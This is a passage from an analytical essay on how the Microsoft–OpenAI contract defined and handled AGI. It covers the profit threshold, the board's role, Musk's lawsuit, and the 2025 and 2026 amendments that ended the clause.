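David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, explained what this meant for the nonprofit. OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their targets. The nonprofit also counted as an investor, and its target was $6.08 billion, the full multiple of 100 on intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. Because that base was so small, the nonprofit would receive only about 2.2% of the $275 billion, while Microsoft would receive a third.

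Schizer's percentage leaves out the nonprofit's main interest, whatever remained after the $275 billion. But he also pointed out that the annual increases would reduce that remainder. If OpenAI eventually distributed $400 billion, the original targets would leave $125 billion for the nonprofit. If every investor's target had first grown by 20% a year for four years, the targets would total about $570 billion, leaving nothing for the nonprofit from that remainder.

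The memo and the report in The Information fit together well. If the earliest investors were entitled to about $100 billion and Microsoft to $92 billion, Microsoft's share made up nearly all of the threshold. The earliest investors must then have been a narrower group than the full list of investors, whose targets came to $275 billion. Microsoft would have lost its claim to new systems only once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. The test did not guarantee Microsoft its money, though, because OpenAI only had to be able to pay, not to have paid. If the threshold was tied to the investors' entitlements rather than fixed, it would also have risen each year from 2025, making AGI harder to reach under the contract.

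### Whether the board could act alone

The "Our structure" page suggested that the directors needed only to apply the Charter's definition. Fortune's 2025 report that OpenAI alone could decide is consistent with that. The Information's report is hard to reconcile with this, because under the wording it gave, a system that met the Charter's definition was not AGI for Microsoft's purposes until it could also earn the required profits.

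Both accounts can be true if the board judged both tests. The passage Willison quotes sets a standard without specifying who applies it. Even then, the directors would have had less freedom than the page suggested. Microsoft would struggle to prove in court that a system did not outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but it could use accountants to dispute a profit forecast. If Microsoft had to agree to the forecast, it could have delayed a finding of AGI for as long as it liked.

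Sources disagree more sharply about whether Microsoft already had rights to AGI. Molo said that the 2023 agreement included them. According to The Decoder, a source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. But according to OpenAI's own page and Nadella's testimony, as Piedmont Exedra reported it, Microsoft gained its rights to post-AGI technology in 2025. Hedley and colleagues also wrote in April 2025 that the contract gave Microsoft no right to AGI, and cited reports that the companies had discussed lifting the restriction. The companies would have had little reason to discuss this if Microsoft had held full rights to AGI since 2023.

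The profit test could reconcile most of this. Microsoft would have kept its rights to a system that met the Charter's definition but fell short of sufficient AGI. Molo could fairly call that access to AGI, and OpenAI could fairly say that Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, because they were using different definitions. This is an inference, and it doesn't account for the reported date of 2030. But it fits the report in The Information, which deserves more weight than the web page on this point because a company takes a legal risk when it misdescribes a contract to its investors. If the report is right, the page was incomplete, because it gave the Charter's definition as the whole test.

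### Why Microsoft accepted the terms

Nadella had seen the danger of depending on OpenAI before he signed. In an April 2022 email, he compared the partnership to Microsoft's early work with IBM, whose personal computers ran on Microsoft's software. He did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. A licence that stopped at AGI left that possibility open, since OpenAI would keep its most valuable product.

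He testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported that he called the decision a "one-way door". Having made it, he wanted access to the intellectual property from the partnership and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge. The engineers at OpenAI and the licence to code and weights served both aims, and neither depended on owning AGI.

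Doubt about AGI is a less convincing explanation. According to the headline of Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, Microsoft "no longer" believed OpenAI could achieve AGI, but the article dates from the companies' later dispute over restructuring. If anything, "no longer" implies that Microsoft had once thought it possible.

Microsoft also had power that did not come from the licence. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft could withhold the computing that OpenAI's technology ran on. Stratechery concluded that the directors "ultimately had no leverage" because OpenAI had never had the capital to be independent.

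The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 without consulting Microsoft. By the next day, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone made the employees' threat to leave more credible and "changed the calculus" for the board.

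Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then resigned, and Nadella joined the discussions about their replacements. He objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Google and Amazon, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said the outgoing directors had formally made the appointments. Even so, Microsoft had influenced the choice of the people who would decide when its rights ended.

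## The reasons for the clause, the objections, and its removal by 2026

OpenAI gave its reasons for the AGI clause in its Charter, on its structure page and in its executives' remarks. Together they make a fairly coherent argument, though readers have to infer some of the links between the steps.

### The argument from the Charter

In its Charter, OpenAI committed itself to AGI that benefits everyone and to avoiding uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified at the 2026 trial that the founders had refused Musk control of the for-profit company because they felt no single person should control AGI. Extending that reasoning to a single corporation is a small inference.

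A cap on returns does not remove this worry, because a company with a licence to AGI could still decide who used it, for what purpose and at what price. The cap might not even have limited Microsoft's profits, because sales of its own products containing AGI would have been Microsoft's revenue and not a return on its investment in OpenAI. OpenAI announced the cap but did not discuss this weakness, which follows from the way investments and licences work.

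AGI therefore had to stay outside the licence. OpenAI wrote on its structure page, which Fanatical Futurist (2023) quoted, that Microsoft had agreed to its "request" to leave AGI and its governance to the nonprofit and humanity at large. If "request" is accurate, the clause was OpenAI's idea. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

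Someone then had to decide when AGI existed. Microsoft would lose from such a finding, and OpenAI's employees and investors had money at stake, which left the nonprofit's directors, who owed no duty to investors. OpenAI said that the board decides and that the directors' duty was to the mission. It did not say that the board had the power because of that duty, but this explanation fits best.

Even if each step of the argument holds, keeping AGI from Microsoft does not give it to anyone else, so the public would have benefited only if the nonprofit had used its control well. The argument also relies on a threshold for AGI, although power could build up well before a system reaches it. For example, a system that outperformed people at 45% of economically valuable work would fall short of "most", so Microsoft could have used it freely.

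### Whether the board was a fit judge

The Charter's definition gave the directors little guidance, and Altman conceded in 2023 that it gave the board "a lot of control". Two days after the board dismissed him that November, the blog New Savanna (2023) asked how the directors would prove a finding of AGI correct if Microsoft sued. It placed the "reality value" of AGI somewhere between that of practical fusion power and that of the Philosopher's Stone, which left plenty of room to negotiate over when OpenAI had achieved it.

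OpenAI could reply that contracts often depend on words as loose as "reasonable" or "material", and that these work because somebody has the authority to apply them. OpenAI had given its directors that authority instead of writing a precise test. This is a fair answer, but it depends entirely on the directors' competence and neutrality.

On competence, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fanatical Futurist that the board consulted outside experts and stakeholders. The nonprofit seems to have had few resources to make its own assessment. According to The Next Web, Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026. He may have been ill informed, but if there were none, the directors would have depended on outside advisers and on the staff of the company they were supposed to supervise. Those staff could have a financial interest in the result.

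Neutrality was a harder problem, because OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI. It could have withheld its new systems from Microsoft and perhaps stopped sharing revenue with it. Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* raised that possibility during the 2025 negotiations. But the independent directors held no equity, so they would not have profited personally from a better deal. OpenAI could also have lost the computing it relied on if few people believed the declaration.

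Microsoft had no published right of appeal. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Fortune in 2023 that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally" without conferring with investors. If Microsoft disputed a declaration, its only formal option would apparently have been to sue. A court might well have asked only whether the directors had decided honestly and within the terms of the contract. That would have been much easier for OpenAI to show than that a system outperformed people at most valuable work.

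However, this objection understates Microsoft's leverage. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's computing and had approval rights over a restructuring, so it could pressure OpenAI long before a court ruled.

### The board after November 2023

Altman's dismissal showed how such pressure might work. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied at the trial demanding Altman's reinstatement, but acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. That is more than twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI in total. Fortune reported that Nadella also said during the crisis that he would push to change the structure of OpenAI's board.

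VentureBeat pointed out that by January 2024, Adam D'Angelo was the only outside director left from the board that had been responsible for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. California Insider quoted one of Musk's lawyers, who later told reporters that Nadella had confirmed he personally vetted and approved the new directors. The lawyer's claim goes further than Nadella's own account of his role, but even that account leaves the board's independence from Microsoft in doubt.

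In OpenAI's defence, the old directors dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft, so the board's legal power was real, but they could not make the decision last. His dismissal did not affect Microsoft's licence, whereas a finding of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology. Microsoft would have had a stronger reason to resist, and more of the directors would have known what resistance could do. This objection to the clause has the most evidence behind it.

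The new directors may still have been willing to rule against Microsoft. They never had to show it, because OpenAI did not declare AGI while the clause was in force.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk argued that OpenAI had already built AGI and that the board would not admit it. His *Complaint* (2024), filed in a California state court on 29 February, alleged that "on information and belief, GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm" and that the model was therefore outside Microsoft's exclusive licence of September 2020. The Decoder explained at the time that lawyers use "on information and belief" for something a party believes but cannot vouch for from direct knowledge.

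His evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and it got 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

None of this shows that GPT-4 met the Charter's definition. An incomplete version of AGI is not yet AGI, and a model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's work. The Decoder also noted that GPT-4 did poorly on the GAIA benchmark, where reasoning was its weak point. Musk described AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", and claimed that GPT-4 surpassed people on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". His wording was looser than the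 Charter's, because a wide variety of tasks can still be far fewer than most.

The licence was another difficulty for Musk's suit. By his own account, the September 2020 agreement licensed GPT-3. Microsoft had since signed larger deals in 2021 and 2023. If the 2023 agreement contained the profit test that The Information reported ten months after he sued, Musk would also have had to show that GPT-4 could earn about $100 billion.

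Musk's argument about the board was stronger. He accepted that it was the board's job to determine AGI, but argued that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked the expertise and independence to do it. They would have "every reason to delay", he wrote, and AGI would always be a day away, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*. He therefore asked the court to rule that GPT-4 and Q*, a project that OpenAI was reportedly developing, were AGI and outside the licence. His concern was the opposite of the fear that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. The directors could have leaned either way, depending on whether OpenAI's managers or Microsoft had more influence over them.

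In its reply in March 2024, OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024). Musk withdrew it and sued again in federal court that August, and only two claims remained by the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The Information reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and did not have to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI.

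### The negotiations of 2025

The companies had reportedly been considering removing the clause since late 2024, when OpenAI was planning to restructure (The Decoder, citing The Information). OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and Microsoft wanted secure access to OpenAI's technology. According to The Information, Microsoft had access until 2030, and the only risk was that OpenAI might cut it off if OpenAI's board decided that AGI had arrived. This conflicts with the publication's earlier report that Microsoft would get everything developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The later account fits better with what the companies then spent months arguing about.

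By June 2025 Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. People familiar with the matter said that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to OODA Loop. Each side's opinion matched its commercial interest, so the two opinions, even if sincere, were a poor basis for settling what AGI meant.

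OpenAI's own research could have complicated its position. Fortune reported that OpenAI had described a five-level scale of AI progress in 2024, in which a level-four system could aid in invention and a level-five system could do the work of an organisation. Such a scale has no obvious point at which AGI begins. OpenAI also had an unpublished paper on the subject, "Five Levels", and denied holding it back to protect its relationship with Microsoft.

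In August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder contrasted this remark with the term's continued use in contracts worth billions. On 11 September, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding in a short statement that gave no terms (Microsoft, 2025). According to Fortune, the talks lasted nearly a year and had been the main obstacle to OpenAI's restructuring.

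### The expert panel and post-AGI rights, October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI published the final terms on 28 October. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which was Microsoft's worry. But because it could not make OpenAI declare AGI at all, it did not address Musk's complaint that the board would put the decision off forever. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would apply.

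The extension of Microsoft's rights was the bigger change. Since 2019 the clause had been meant to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence, but the licence now included it. The consequences of a finding of AGI would now be mostly commercial. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was due to end in 2030 in any case. It would keep the model weights and the code needed to run and adapt the models, so it could go on using an AGI that OpenAI had built.

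Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The companies listed this among the terms that had changed, which suggests that some restriction had lasted until then, despite Stratechery's understanding that the 2023 agreement had removed it. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration of AGI, it had to keep its models within limits on computing power. The companies said these limits were far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

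Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained that the restructuring also removed the caps on profit. OpenAI therefore gave up its limit on investors' returns and its bar on Microsoft's use of AGI in the same month. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April 2025 open letter, listed the nonprofit's governance of AGI among the safeguards that the restructuring ended.

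Some oversight remained. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors, who must not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. But Transformer noted that the two boards had almost the same members. It is also unclear whether a declaration of AGI would have counted as a safety issue or a commercial one.

### February and April 2026

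The new arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal had not changed. It said, "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). The contract therefore still defined AGI, although the companies did not publish the definition.

On 27 April they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft posted the same list of terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Compared with the October terms, the changes that bear on AGI were these:

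| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including post-AGI models | Through 2032, with no mention of AGI |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No mention |
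| Expert panel | To verify any declaration by OpenAI | No mention |

Commentators took the new wording on payments to mean that the AGI clause was over, though neither company announced this. Willison concluded that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell", and cited The Verge for the same view. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read the wording the same way. Nusca (2026), in *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury*, wrote that the companies had removed the line about OpenAI halting payments if it achieved AGI.

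They are almost certainly right about the payments, and exclusivity can no longer end at AGI because it has already ended. But the companies did not mention the research methods, the panel or the limits on computing power, so some reference to AGI may remain in the contract. Any such reference probably matters little, since Microsoft's access to research methods was due to end in 2030 anyway.

Both companies had reasons to prefer fixed dates. OpenAI got a limit on its total payments and the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI, and AGI could no longer bring an early end to the 20% revenue share that OpenAI paid it. Microsoft also relied heavily on OpenAI as a customer. Foley reported that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion,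 more than twenty times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

A later HotHardware article, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, still described the April agreement as in force.
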